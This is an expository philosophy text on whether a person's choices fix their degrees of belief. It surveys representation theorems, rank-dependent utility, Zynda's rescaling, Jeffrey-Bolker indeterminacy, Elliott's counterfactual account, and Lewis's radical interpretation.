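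The economist Jacques Drèze developed this idea from 1961 onwards. Economists came to think that choices could reveal credences only when people can influence the event in question. That is a strange condition for opinions about the weather, which people can't influence. Baccelli shows that such influence can be enough, but only if we assume that the value of a prize doesn't also depend on which option the person chose. Without that assumption, the original problem comes back for each option separately. It is hard to say what such a dependence would amount to in ordinary life. If we ignore it, the case of Tom and Bea refutes the claim that bets settle credences but not the determination claim, because the two don't share *every* choice disposition.

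Baccelli also argues that influence isn't necessary, because some people who break the rules of expected utility theory are easier to read than Tom. Suppose Hugo thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each ticket by the least favourable number in that range. He uses 0.4 for rain when he considers a rain ticket and 0.6 when he considers a dry-weather ticket. To redescribe him as someone like Bea, we would have to multiply the utility of money by some number *r* if it rains and *d* if it stays dry, then adjust his credences to compensate. The adjusted credences in rain and no rain must still add up to 1 for each ticket:

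0.4/*r* + 0.6/*d* = 1

0.6/*r* + 0.4/*d* = 1

The only solution is *r* = *d* = 1, so money must be worth the same to Hugo in any weather. This again assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the option chosen.

Baccelli doesn't think this rescues the project of inferring beliefs from choices. Whether it works depends on what kind of beliefs a person has, which is what the observer wanted to find out. The range we infer from Hugo's choices may also reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as an opinion about the weather.

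### Attitudes to risk

People can also be cautious about odds that they have a definite opinion about. Ravi has a credence of 0.7 in rain and values every cent equally in any weather, but he gives a good outcome less weight than its probability. Rank-dependent utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed further, describes such people with a function *r* that turns credences into weights. An option with two possible outcomes then has the value

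U(worse outcome) + *r*(credence in better outcome) × [U(better outcome) − U(worse outcome)]

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. For Ravi, *r*(*p*) = *p*². A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 0.7² = 0.49 to him, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 0.3² = 0.09.

Ravi's values for the two tickets add up to 0.58. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so under expected utility theory the values would have to add up to the utility of a guaranteed dollar, which is 1 on his scale. This requirement holds even for Bea, whose tickets are worth 2/3 each and whose guaranteed dollar is worth 4/3. Ravi therefore departs from expected utility theory.

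However, we know this only because we know his utilities. Ravi's prices are 49 and 9 cents. Clara follows expected utility theory exactly, but her prices are the same because each extra cent gives her less utility than the last. To tell them apart, their friend could offer a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 25 cents if it doesn't. For Clara, its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, the same as about 72 cents in cash. For Ravi, it is worth 0.25 + 0.49 × 0.75 = 0.6175, or about 62 cents.

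If the friend didn't know the shape of anyone's utility, he could look for inconsistencies in the scale he built by Ramsey's method. Ravi's answers would put 6 cents at 1/4, 25 cents at 1/2 and 44 cents at 3/4. An even chance of 6 cents or 44 cents should then be exactly as good as 25 cents, but Ravi would swap it for 16 cents.

This shows that something is unusual about Ravi, but not what. Sofia puts the same values on the two tickets as Ravi does, but her state of mind is different. She has seen no forecast and thinks she has little reason to expect either rain or no rain. Her degree of belief is 0.49 in rain and 0.09 in no rain, and she uses these numbers without adjusting them. They don't add up to 1, as probabilities should, but a person might have such beliefs even if the beliefs are irrational.

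A lottery may distinguish Ravi from Sofia. Ravi squares the lottery's odds too, so he finds the rain ticket as good as a 70% chance of a dollar. If Sofia takes stated odds at face value, she finds it as good as a 49% chance. But suppose she treats the lottery as she treats the weather, so that her degree of belief in winning is only 0.49 when the stated chance is 70%. Then no choice between tickets or lotteries distinguishes her from Ravi. Insisting that her beliefs about ten equally likely balls must add up to 1 would assume that they follow the laws of probability, which is the point in dispute. To tell the two apart, we would have to ask her how likely she thinks rain is, or look at her evidence. Baccelli notes that numbers like 0.49 and 0.09, when inferred from choices, seem to combine belief with attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty.

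*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott 2026) shows that the same redescription is possible for people who follow expected utility theory perfectly. We have described Ines as 0.7 confident of rain, with no special attitude to risk. We could instead describe her as 0.49 confident of rain and 0.09 confident of no rain, with a fondness for risk that makes her use the square root of each number when she chooses. The square roots are 0.7 and 0.3, so she makes the same choices as before.

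We could also explain Ines's choices with credences that add up to 1. Suppose she is 0.8 confident of rain and 0.2 confident of no rain, but her attitude to risk makes her treat 0.8 as 0.7 and 0.2 as 0.3 when she chooses. The bag of ten balls does help in this case. Ines finds the rain ticket as good as a ticket on seven of the balls, and her credence that one of those seven will come up is 0.7. So if her attitude to risk is the same for weather as for balls, her credence in rain must also be 0.7, whatever that attitude is.

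### Whether a new scale is a new belief

The best-known example of this kind comes from Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Take each of a person's credences *p* and replace it with 9*p* + 1. Certainty becomes 10, and certainty that something is false becomes 1. Ines now believes to degree 7.3 that it will rain and to degree 3.7 that it won't. To keep her choices the same, change the decision rule as well. For each possible outcome, multiply the degree of belief by the utility, then subtract the utility:

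(9*p* + 1) × U − U = 9*p* × U

The rule gives every option nine times its ordinary expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. Elliott adds a version that replaces *p* with 10 to the power *p*. The new rule raises each degree of belief to the power of the outcome's utility, then multiplies the results. The table shows what happens to Ines's choice between the rain ticket and cash.

| | *p* | 9*p* + 1 | 10 to the power *p* |
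|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief in rain | 0.7 | 7.3 | 5.01 |
| Degree of belief in no rain | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.00 |
| Value of 60 cents | 0.6 | 5.4 | 3.98 |
| Value of the rain ticket | 0.7 | 6.3 | 5.01 |
| Value of 80 cents | 0.8 | 7.2 | 6.31 |

In every column she takes the ticket over 60 cents and 80 cents over the ticket. But only in the first column do the degrees of belief in rain and no rain add up to 10, the number for certainty. In the second they add up to 11, and in the third their product is 10.

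Zynda concluded that Savage's theorem and others like it can't show, on their own, that anyone's degrees of belief really obey the laws of probability. We could add a reason, such as simplicity, for treating the ordinary description as the only true one. Or we could be less realist about degrees of belief, treating them as a way of interpreting preferences or as facts without numbers, such as being more confident of rain than of snow.

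It is unclear whether someone who believes in rain to degree 7.3 is in a different state of mind from Ines. The philosopher Alan Hájek replied to Zynda in 2008 that probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability, is about probabilities as mathematicians define them, and 9*p* + 1 isn't one. Elliott answers that this matters only if a person's credences have a single correct set of numbers. He suspects that credences are patterns of connections in the brain, which don't literally sum to any number. If probabilism requires only that some probability function accurately represents a person's credences, other functions may represent them too.

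He compares credence with length. If we join a 2-metre plank to a 3-metre plank, the lengths add up to 5 metres. But we could also record the lengths of the same planks as 10 to the power of the number of metres. The planks then have lengths of 100 and 1,000, and we multiply to get 100,000 for the pair.

We do have to rewrite any law that mentions length. Hooke's law makes the force on a spring proportional to how far it has stretched. An unstretched spring has stretched 0 metres, which is 1 on the new scale. Putting 1 into the old equation gives a force for a spring that nobody is pulling, so we change the equation, just as Zynda changed the rule for expected utility. Elliott therefore answers that 9*p* + 1, used with the new rule, is the same belief on a different scale. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly treats the range from 0 to 1 as a convention, not a demand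 of rationality.

Without a limit, this answer would make every description that fits someone's choices equivalent. According to Elliott, two decision theories describe the same psychology only if we can convert one into the other by fixed rules, with one rule for credences and a separate one for utilities. The rules must work for every combination of credences and utilities and preserve all preferences. Zynda's example meets these conditions because 0.7 always becomes 7.3, whatever the belief is about and whatever the person wants.

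Bea fails this test. Converting Tom's credences to hers would turn his 1/2 in rain into 1/3 and his 1/2 in no rain into 2/3, and no rule can turn the same number into both. So Tom and Bea differ psychologically. The redescription of Ines as 0.49 confident and fond of risk also fails on the usual reading, because it adds an attitude that the original description lacks. Elliott allows another reading, on which the 0.49 and the square root are two components of the single state that we first described as 0.7. But even then the 0.49 isn't her credence on a new scale, because it is only one component of that state.

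Other philosophers disagree about which of these differences are real. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and probabilities only summarise them, so even Tom's and Bea's numbers are two summaries of the same preferences. Zynda suggested that only what all the fitting functions share is real, which many readers took to mean that credences are just an ordering from least to most confident. Elliott objects that a scale in metres and his multiplying scale don't share addition either, yet we still learn something true about planks by adding metres. On his view, saying that Ines is *much* more confident of rain than of snow can still be meaningful.

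If he is right, no evidence could distinguish Ines from someone whose degree of belief in rain is 7.3, because both descriptions fit the same person. Evidence would matter only if someone literally had a number in mind, and then we could ask them what it was.

### Credences and values that shift together

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a person's credences can change by more than a rescaling without changing any of their preferences. People rank propositions, including ones about their own choices such as "I bet on rain", by how good it would be if each were true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given that the proposition is true. This makes the theory a form of evidential decision theory.

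Let C(*X*) be a person's credence in a proposition and V(*X*) its value, and set the value of the whole space of possibilities at 0. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that, for some numbers *k* other than 0, this second pair fits the same preferences:

C′(*X*) = C(*X*)(1 + *k*V(*X*))

V′(*X*) = V(*X*)(1 + *k*)/(1 + *k*V(*X*))

Suppose Vera has agreed to bet a dollar at even odds and has only to decide whether to bet on rain or on dry weather. She thinks the two equally likely, and she is as likely to choose one bet as the other. Winning is worth 1 to her and losing is worth −1. Her credence in each is 0.5, so the average is 0, as it should be. If *k* = 1/2, we get a second person, Walt:

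credence in winning = 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75

credence in losing = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

value of winning = 1 × 1.5/1.5 = 1

value of losing = −1 × 1.5/0.5 = −3

Walt is more confident than Vera that he will win, but losing would be three times as bad for him. His average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, the same as hers. The ranking of all other propositions also stays the same, because a proposition's new value depends only on its old value and rises with it. If we multiply the two formulas, each product of credence and value grows by the same factor, 1 + *k*. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, a philosophical blog post, says in effect that we can learn at most these products from preferences, not how much credence and value each contribute.

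Elliott's test shows that this isn't a new scale. Vera's two credences of 0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25, whereas a fixed rule would convert equal credences to equal values. Walt, rather oddly, treats his own choice as a sign of what the weather will be. He thinks rain is no more likely than dry weather, but he is 0.75 confident of rain if he bets on rain, and 0.75 confident of dry weather if he bets on dry weather.

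If people choose as Jeffrey's theory describes, no choice will distinguish Walt from Vera. Offering them the button that makes rain more likely won't help, because pressing it is one more proposition in a ranking they share. So this pair is a better counterexample to the determination claim than Tom and Bea. But we could still ask Walt whether he thinks his bets predict the weather, and check whether anything in his experience supports that belief.

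However, the example depends on the decision theory. Suppose the friend offers to call off the bet, which would be worth 0. Under Jeffrey's theory, Vera and Walt are both indifferent between betting and calling it off. Under causal decision theory, Walt would ignore what his choice indicates about rain and use his plain credence of 0.5. Either bet would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 to him, so he would call it off, while Vera would still be indifferent.

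One way to restore uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory is to assume there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for a person. 1 + *k*V(*X*) must stay above 0, or some credences would fall to 0 or below. If Vera's values run from −1 to 1, any *k* between −1 and 1 is allowed, and her credence in winning could become anything between 0 and 1. But if her values have no upper or lower limit, every *k* except 0 makes 1 + *k*V(*X*) fall to 0 or below for some *X*, so only her original credences remain.

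James Joyce and others find such assumptions implausible. However much Vera wanted or dreaded something, there would have to be something else she wanted or dreaded twice as much. It is hard to see why rational preferences should require this, and nobody could confirm it by watching her choose. In a 1999 book, Joyce instead started from both people's preferences and their judgements about which propositions are more likely. These judgements distinguish Vera from Walt, since only Walt thinks he is more likely to win than to lose, but using them means no longer inferring credences from preferences alone.

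The blog post also reconstructs an argument by David Lewis that leaves credences even less settled. Consider all the ways Vera might act, each described in full, and suppose none of them settles whether undiscovered emeralds are green or blue. For each way of acting, take all her credence in the possible worlds where she acts that way, and move it to a single one of them where the emeralds are blue. Then give that world the average value of those worlds, weighted by her original credences. Each option keeps the same expected value, so her preferences stay the same, but she is now certain that undiscovered emeralds are blue, and we could make her equally certain that they are green by choosing worlds with green emeralds instead.

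Savage would offer Vera a bet on the emeralds. His method assumes that she can choose options that guarantee a given outcome, and that a gamble can lead to exactly the same outcome. The post calls this unrealistic, because a world where Vera gambled and won always has a different history from one where she took the prize. But it suggests that a weaker assumption might be enough under causal decision theory, such as that people mostly don't care which choices led to the state they end up in. Lewis didn't rely on choices alone, and someone who has only seen green emeralds has little reason to be certain that the rest are blue.

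### Whether a measurement can rest on an idealisation

Someone who measures credences from bets can reply that all measurement relies on simplifications. A spring balance converts a length into a weight by assuming that the spring stretches in proportion to the load. No spring does this exactly, and an overloaded one is far off, but the balance is still accurate enough for weighing groceries. Elliott defends Ramsey's formula on similar grounds, since he thinks it undoubtedly gets something right about how confidence affects choice.

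Ines's friend could also partly check his assumptions by repeating his measurement with chocolate, or an hour's help in the garden, in place of money. If Bea likes chocolate equally in all weathers, her choices about chocolate will suggest a credence of 1/3 in rain, while her choices about money suggest 1/2. He will then know that the weather affects the value of at least one of the prizes. If Ines's choices suggest 0.7 for every prize he tries, either the weather doesn't affect the prizes' value to her or it changes all their values by the same factor. The first explanation is simpler.

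Baccelli would not accept this solution, because it assumes away the kind of state-dependent utility that choices can't detect. The greengrocer can test his spring with an object whose weight he already knows. The nearest equivalent for credences is an experiment with announced odds, like the one with the two urns. If the credence we infer from people's choices is right when a bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones, we have some reason to trust the same method for rain. But this test requires us to assume that people believe the announced odds, and we base that assumption on what they have seen or heard, not on their choices.

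## How functionalists define credence by its links to choice

In a 2007 paper called *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, Eriksson and Hájek imagined a Zen monk who wants nothing. He gazes across a valley, confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. Asking him to bet on it would not reveal his confidence, "for he is indifferent among all things". If such a monk is possible, they argued, then no account that ties credences to preferences by definition can be right.

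### A monk with credences and no preferences

To see why the monk's choices reveal nothing, take two such monks, whom Elliott calls Zee and Zed. Suppose Zee's credence in rain is 0.3 and Zed's is 0.7. Neither cares how anything turns out, so every outcome has the same utility for both of them, say 5. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains then has these expected utilities:

Zee: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5

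Zed: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5

Every other option also has an expected utility of 5, because each monk gives every outcome a utility of 5 and has credences that add up to 1. Ramsey's formula doesn't help either. It divides the difference in utility between the ticket and nothing by the difference between a dollar and nothing. For the monks this is (5 − 5)/(5 − 5), or 0/0, which is undefined.

So Zee and Zed, given their present desires, would make the same choices whatever anyone offered them, but their credences differ. If two such agents are possible, the determination claim is false when "choice dispositions" has its ordinary meaning, and so is the constitutive claim.

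A common reply is that nobody could be so indifferent, since even a monk would surely rather stop suffering than get a kick in the shins. A single preference like this could be enough to start measuring his credences. If he preferred hot tea to cold, a friend could offer him hot tea if the mountain is Everest and cold tea if it isn't. But Elliott thinks that total indifference is at least conceivable, and that critics can make the same point without it. Savage's conditions already exclude the monk, because they require a person to prefer some outcome to another. To get a unique set of credences, Savage also had to assume that people can rank every possible pairing of outcomes with states of the world. James Joyce complained that such uniqueness results are "mostly smoke and mirrors", because they depend on implausibly rich sets of options. Without such assumptions, even people with ordinary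 desires can share all their preferences but differ in their credences, as Vera and Walt did.

Ramsey and Savage could accept all this. Each offered a way to measure the credences of people whose preferences meet certain conditions, and each allowed that people who violate those conditions also have credences. The monk example shows that their accounts are incomplete, but neither claimed that preferences determine everyone's credences.

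### Credence as a primitive notion

Eriksson and Hájek argued that the accounts of de Finetti, Ramsey, Jeffrey, Lewis and Maher all fail, and drew the more radical conclusion that we should treat "degree of belief" as a primitive concept. Geometers can leave "point" undefined and still prove a great deal about points. Similarly, a theory of rationality can require credences to obey the laws of probability, and can describe how they should guide choices, without defining them. On this view the monk is not a problem, because having a credence does not consist in wanting or choosing anything.

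This needn't make credences mysterious. Someone who can't define "credence" could still learn from neuroscience that each credence is a certain state of the brain. Similarly, people had a concept of water long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O.

Elliott's case against leaving preferences out of an account of credence mainly concerns numerical degrees of belief. Suppose one condition makes it true that a woman believes a proposition to degree 0.5, and another makes it true that she believes it to degree 0.6. Elliott would expect something about the two conditions to explain why she is more confident in the second, though he allows that perhaps nothing does. Preferences offer an explanation, because a ticket that pays a prize if the proposition is true is worth half as much to her as the prize itself in the first case, and six-tenths as much in the second.

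A primitivist might instead look for the explanation in comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, and show that these fit a numerical scale if they follow certain rules. Elliott recognises this as a rival to his own account. The monk example doesn't settle which account is right, because it refutes only definitions in terms of a person's current preferences.

### Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs

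An observer can learn nothing about the monk's credences from his preferences. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe a case in which an observer would be misled. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he dearly wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Anyone who applied a representation theorem to his preferences would get the credences he had before the blow.

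The theorem is still correct, because it shows only that Holmes chooses as if he had those credences. Meacham and Weisberg give the analogy of a cash machine, which we could describe as a tireless human bank teller although it isn't one.

One could object that Holmes's condition is impossible, because some law of psychology, or the meaning of "credence", connects what people believe to what they prefer. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this connection is the kind of extra assumption that a definition based on a theorem needs. They then argue that the assumption is inadequate whether it is treated as an empirical claim or as a stipulation.

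Suppose the theory is an empirical claim that people's preferences meet the theorem's conditions and that the resulting numbers are their credences. Much of people's behaviour is evidence against this. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but wouldn't make the same drive to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. Some drive three extra miles for cheaper petrol and spend more on the drive than they save. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people consistently violated one of Savage's conditions, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that preferences are often circular. We could defend the theory by supposing that people get a special thrill from cheap groceries. But if we count every impulse and bias as part of utility, then utility is only what remains of a preference once we have taken out belief, and it no longer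 measures what people want.

Against the defense that the theorem describes people only approximately, Meacham and Weisberg argue that other theories, including rank-dependent utility theory, approximate people's choices better. It is still roughly true that people will stake more on what they are more confident of, but we can know this without a theorem.

The defender could instead claim only that if someone's preferences did meet the conditions, the theorem would correctly identify her credences. Meacham and Weisberg say there is no evidence for this either. Preferences could become orderly in many ways, and some people with orderly preferences would be like Bea, whose dollar is worth more in the rain, so the theorem would assign them the wrong credences. The conditional claim also does not cover the credences that people with disorderly preferences have now.

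The remaining option is to stipulate that a person's "degrees of belief" are whatever numbers the theorem assigns. No experiment could refute this stipulation, but if real people's preferences violate the theorem's conditions, they have no degrees of belief in this sense, and Ines's friend still doesn't know how confident Ines is of rain. An economist could adopt the stipulation for a limited purpose, but it wouldn't define the confidence Ines has. It would also leave decision theorists with no advice to give, because anyone who had such degrees of belief would already be maximising expected utility.

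This dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define credence with a theorem alone. One response is to prove a theorem with less demanding conditions. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, allows people to have credences that break the laws of probability, and requires them to maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. But even with a theorem of this kind, he doesn't believe that preferences settle everything about a person's credences. For instance, it is hard to tell from her preferences which propositions she has any opinion about, and they leave out how her credences respond to what she sees.

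### How Lewis would interpret Karl

Functionalists can use those further facts. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the particles that compose him, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. From this we have to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis later revised his answer, and by 1983 it had four parts.

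An interpreter starts with how Karl behaves and would behave. A good interpretation gives him credences and utilities that make sense of his behaviour, which for Lewis meant roughly that the behaviour maximises expected utility. Lewis wanted the theory of choice to be a tidied-up version of common sense, so it could allow for the foolish things people do when drunk, tired or under stress.

Next, consider what Karl would do if he learned something new. Suppose two interpretations both give him a credence of 0.7 in rain. On one of them he trusts his barometer, and thinks it has an 80% chance of falling if rain is on the way and a 20% chance if it isn't. On the other he thinks the barometer is broken. Both predict that he would now prefer a $1 rain ticket to 60 cents. If he saw the barometer fall, his credence on the first interpretation should become

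(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56/0.62, or about 0.9

On the second interpretation, it should stay at 0.7. If Karl valued every cent equally and we then offered him 80 cents for the ticket, he would refuse on the first interpretation and accept on the second.

Lewis expected many bizarre interpretations to survive both tests. For example, he thought we could reinterpret someone as certain that undiscovered emeralds are blue without changing her preferences. So he added principles of charity, which favour credences and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life. These principles count against the blue-emerald interpretation, and they would also help us interpret Tom and Bea. Bea's bus fares make it reasonable for her to value money more on wet days, but nothing in Tom's life would support interpreting him that way.

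Finally, Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, said that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is one human being among many. He proposed that we identify the physical states that people can be in, find out what each state typically does in members of the species, and choose the interpretation of those states that works best overall. If a certain brain state typically makes people act as though rain is likely, then Karl is confident of rain when he is in that state, even if he is what Lewis called a madman and a peculiarity of his own brain makes him leave his umbrella at home.

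Elliott thinks that Zee and Zed are still a problem. New evidence won't distinguish them, because people who care about nothing will still have no preferences after learning something. Charity won't distinguish them either if they grew up in the same monastery and saw the same skies. Even if the same evidence can't justify both 0.3 and 0.7, that would mean only that one of the monks is irrational, and irrational people have credences too. Lewis's final step might distinguish them if other people with ordinary desires are sometimes in the same brain states, but we can imagine a whole species of such monks, in which nobody has ordinary desires.

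### Changing what the monks want

Elliott's solution is to ask what Zee and Zed would prefer if their credences stayed the same but their desires changed. He explains it with a robot called Robo. Robo's designers built it to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory, and it works as they intended. Its head contains two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", which we can watch through a see-through casing without interfering. Each compartment can be in many states, and the two states together determine how Robo would choose. But different combinations often lead to the same choices, so nobody can tell from those choices alone what state either compartment is in.

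We can learn more by keeping the bel compartment in one state and working out how Robo would rank its options with each possible state of the des compartment. This gives us a map of all the preferences that the bel state could produce. We then look for credences for which the decision theory predicts the same map.

Let Zee and Zed be two robots of this kind. They can get tea, water or juice, and we will look at three of their options:

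- the rain bet: tea if it rains, water if it doesn't
- the dry bet: water if it rains, tea if it doesn't
- juice whatever the weather

The table shows how they rank these options with four states of the des compartment. The numbers in brackets are expected utilities.

| Utility of tea, water and juice | Zee (credence in rain 0.3) | Zed (credence in rain 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | indifferent among all three (0) | indifferent among all three (0) |
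| 1, 0, 0.3 | dry bet (0.7), then rain bet and juice (0.3) | rain bet (0.7), then dry bet and juice (0.3) |
| 1, 0, 0.7 | dry bet and juice (0.7), then rain bet (0.3) | rain bet and juice (0.7), then dry bet (0.3) |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | rain bet (0.7), juice (0.5), dry bet (0.3) | dry bet (0.7), juice (0.5), rain bet (0.3) |

In the top row the robots are as indifferent as the monks, and we can't tell them apart. The other rows show that their bel compartments work differently.

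We don't know at the start which desires each des state represents, so we can't compare the robots row by row. A preference for the rain bet alone would not show which robot we were looking at, because Zee has that preference in the last row and Zed has it in the second. But we can also ask whether the robot would rather have tea or water for certain. Whenever Zee prefers tea to water, it prefers the dry bet to the rain bet, whereas Zed prefers the rain bet whenever it prefers tea to water. No des state can make Zed prefer both tea to water and the dry bet to the rain bet, so the robots' maps are different even if nobody has labelled the desires.

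Elliott calls his general claim Counterfactual P-Uniqueness: different credences always produce different maps. He argues for it without fully proving it, because he doesn't want to commit to one exact decision theory. Suppose two agents have different credences in some proposition, and both assign three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and the first agent's credence. Only the first agent will be indifferent between the third outcome and a bet that yields the best outcome if the proposition is true and the worst if it is false. Elliott adds that no other desires would give the second agent the same overall pattern of preferences as the first.

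### Where the uniqueness claim holds

Whether he is right depends partly on the number of options. Three drinks give nine options, since any of the three can go with rain and any of the three with dry weather. A robot whose credence in rain is 0.2 can rank these nine in exactly the same ways as a robot whose credence is 0.3. For example, suppose both robots give tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. If juice has a utility of 0.22 for the first robot and 0.35 for the second, they rank all nine options in the same order.

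We could tell these two robots apart with enough extra drinks, or with a bag of ten balls if both robots thought each ball equally likely to be drawn. But any finite list of options allows only finitely many rankings, and there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so some different credences must produce the same map. A limited supply of outcomes or events therefore gives only a range of possible credences. To recover exact credences, we would need an endless supply, the kind of assumption that Joyce found implausible.

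Elliott's method does work on Vera and Walt, whose preferences are the same under Jeffrey's decision theory. Suppose they both stop caring about money and want only rain. Vera thinks rain equally likely whichever way she bets, so she is indifferent between the two bets. Walt is more confident of rain if he bets on it, so under Jeffrey's theory he prefers the bet on rain. Walt couldn't have Vera's new ranking under any other desires, because anyone with his credences who finds all rainy outcomes equally good, and better than all dry ones, will prefer the bet on rain. So this pair refutes the determination claim for choices under present desires, but not for choices under every possible desire.

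Tom and Bea are more of a problem. Suppose we have concluded that one state of Robo's bel compartment is a credence of 0.3 in rain and another is a credence of 0.7. A rival interpreter says that the credences are really 3/17 and 7/13, or about 0.18 and 0.54, and that every outcome is worth twice as much to Robo in the rain as we thought. Take an option that we think is worth *A* if it rains and *B* if it doesn't. For the first bel state, the two interpretations give these expected utilities:

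ours: 0.3*A* + 0.7*B*

hers: 3/17 × 2*A* + 14/17 × *B* = 20/17 × (0.3*A* + 0.7*B*)

Her figure is always 20/17 of ours, so both interpretations predict the same rankings in every state of the des compartment. For the second bel state, her figure is always 20/13 of ours. She can convert every other credence in the same way. The complete map of Robo's preferences therefore fits two sets of credences.

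Uniqueness fails here because we haven't restricted the agent's possible desires enough, whereas Elliott warns that it might fail if we restrict them severely. Elliott's own argument avoids the problem by giving each outcome the same utility whether or not the proposition is true. Lewis's emeralds example raises a similar difficulty. If *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* reconstructs his argument correctly, then under Jeffrey's theory, someone certain that emeralds are blue could, with suitably strange desires, rank her actions in any way that someone who expects them to be green could.

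One remedy is to give Robo options that make rain more likely, like the button in the case of Tom and Bea. Another is to reject the rival interpretation because it would be strange for a robot to value every drink twice as much in the rain, no matter what else it wanted. But this is an appeal to charity, so it relies on more than the map of preferences. Elliott would not mind, since he says that one could define credences entirely by their links to actual and possible preferences but doesn't think this is the right way to do it.

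### From robots to people

Elliott prefers preference functionalism. On this view, to have a certain credence is to be in a state that, in a typical, well-functioning human, comes closest to having the causes and effects of that credence. Its effects on preferences matter most, including the preferences a person would have if their desires were different. Elliott also includes other causes and effects, partly in response to the philosopher David Christensen, who stressed how many there are.

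This definition answers some of Meacham and Weisberg's objections. It doesn't require anyone to follow expected utility theory exactly, and if psychologists find a better theory of choice, functionalists can use that one. It also doesn't depend only on what people would do if they were perfectly rational. People's desires often change while many of their beliefs stay the same. After a large lunch, Ines no longer wants a sandwich, but she is just as confident that it will rain. Psychologists can therefore learn something about how one credence works with different desires. But the definition is less precise than one based on a theorem, since a brain state might fit a credence of 0.7 about as well as 0.72.

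People are also harder to interpret than Robo. We could find Robo's credences because its designers had put them in a separate compartment. Nobody has found such a compartment in the brain, and Elliott expects human psychology to match any decision theory only roughly. Changing a person's desires may also change their beliefs, which doesn't happen with Robo. To use Elliott's method on Ines, we would need to identify the state that carries her credence, so that we could say what she would choose if that state had stayed the same.

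Ines's friend can't do any of this by making offers to her. Elliott says he isn't trying to explain how anyone could discover credences by observing choices. His reply supports the determination claim in its broadest form, at least for agents who work as they should and whose desires aren't too strange. It gives much less support to the evidential claim, because an observer would have to know how the agent would choose with desires it has never had.

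Holmes is an exception even to the determination claim. The definition depends on what a state does in typical people, so Holmes can have Moriarty's credences after the blow to his head even though they no longer guide his choices. The same brain states would guide the choices of someone without the injury. If two men had a worse injury that made them follow the same fixed routine whatever they believed or wanted, they would always make the same choices, but their credences could still differ. Elliott accepts this kind of consequence because he claims only a strong correlation between credences and preferences.

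Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* (forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*) that defining credences by what is typical makes Lewis's account far too permissive if "typical" means statistically normal. In a large population, no individual makes much difference to what is typical. If a man moved to Los Angeles and someone two feet shorter left, the average height in the city would rise by about 150 nanometres.

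Suppose brain state B typically has the causes and effects of a 0.7 credence in rain, and brain state C typically has those of a 0.3 credence. We can define an artificial state that George is in whenever he is in C, and that everyone else is in whenever they are in B. Across the whole population, this state's typical causes and effects are almost exactly the same as B's. So we could identify it with the 0.7 credence without contradicting the statistics, and George would then have a 0.7 credence in rain whenever he is in C. Elliott concludes that, by similar reasoning, we could interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs. He takes this as a reason to repair Lewis's account rather than abandon it. One repair he considers appeals to naturalness, the idea that some ways of grouping things are less arbitrary than others.

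*Mad Belief?* rejects the appeal to typical people, at least for belief. A state that plays the role of a belief in other people but not in Daiyu is not a belief of Daiyu's, even though an organ that doesn't pump blood might still be a heart because organs like it usually do. If the same holds for credences, Holmes doesn't have Moriarty's credences if they play no part in how he thinks or acts. He might still have them if they shaped his fears, his guesses or what surprised him.

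## What credences do besides guiding choice

Credences have many effects besides choices. For example, Holmes's fears and surprises might show what he believes after the blow to his head. Christensen (2001) argued in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that because of these effects, we have no good reason to define credence by preference alone.

### Christensen's argument

He criticizes the view that a credence is whatever combines with utilities to produce preferences, by way of expected utility. He reads this view charitably, as something like a scientific definition. We explain why a man sold a stock by saying that he became more confident it would fall, and the definition identifies confidence with whatever explains choices in this way.

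Christensen's first premise is that a definition of credence must capture the state people already had in mind when they asked how confident they should be. Ramsey had a narrower aim. He doubted that anyone could measure feelings of conviction, and said that what mattered was belief as a basis for action. Christensen grants that a good theory can overrule what people think they find by introspection, but he thinks a definition based on preference leaves out much more.

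His second premise is that confidence affects more than preferences. A woman does well at a party because she is confident people will like her, and an athlete performs badly because he doubts he will succeed. A meteorologist becomes more confident of rain when she changes her mind about where the weather systems are. A man in a film grows more frightened as he grows more confident that a stranger is walking around his house. Christensen also mentions the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they are confident they have taken an effective medicine.

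Someone who defines credence by choice could try to explain some of these effects as results of a choice. The athlete may decide not to try as hard, for example, but people don't choose to be afraid.

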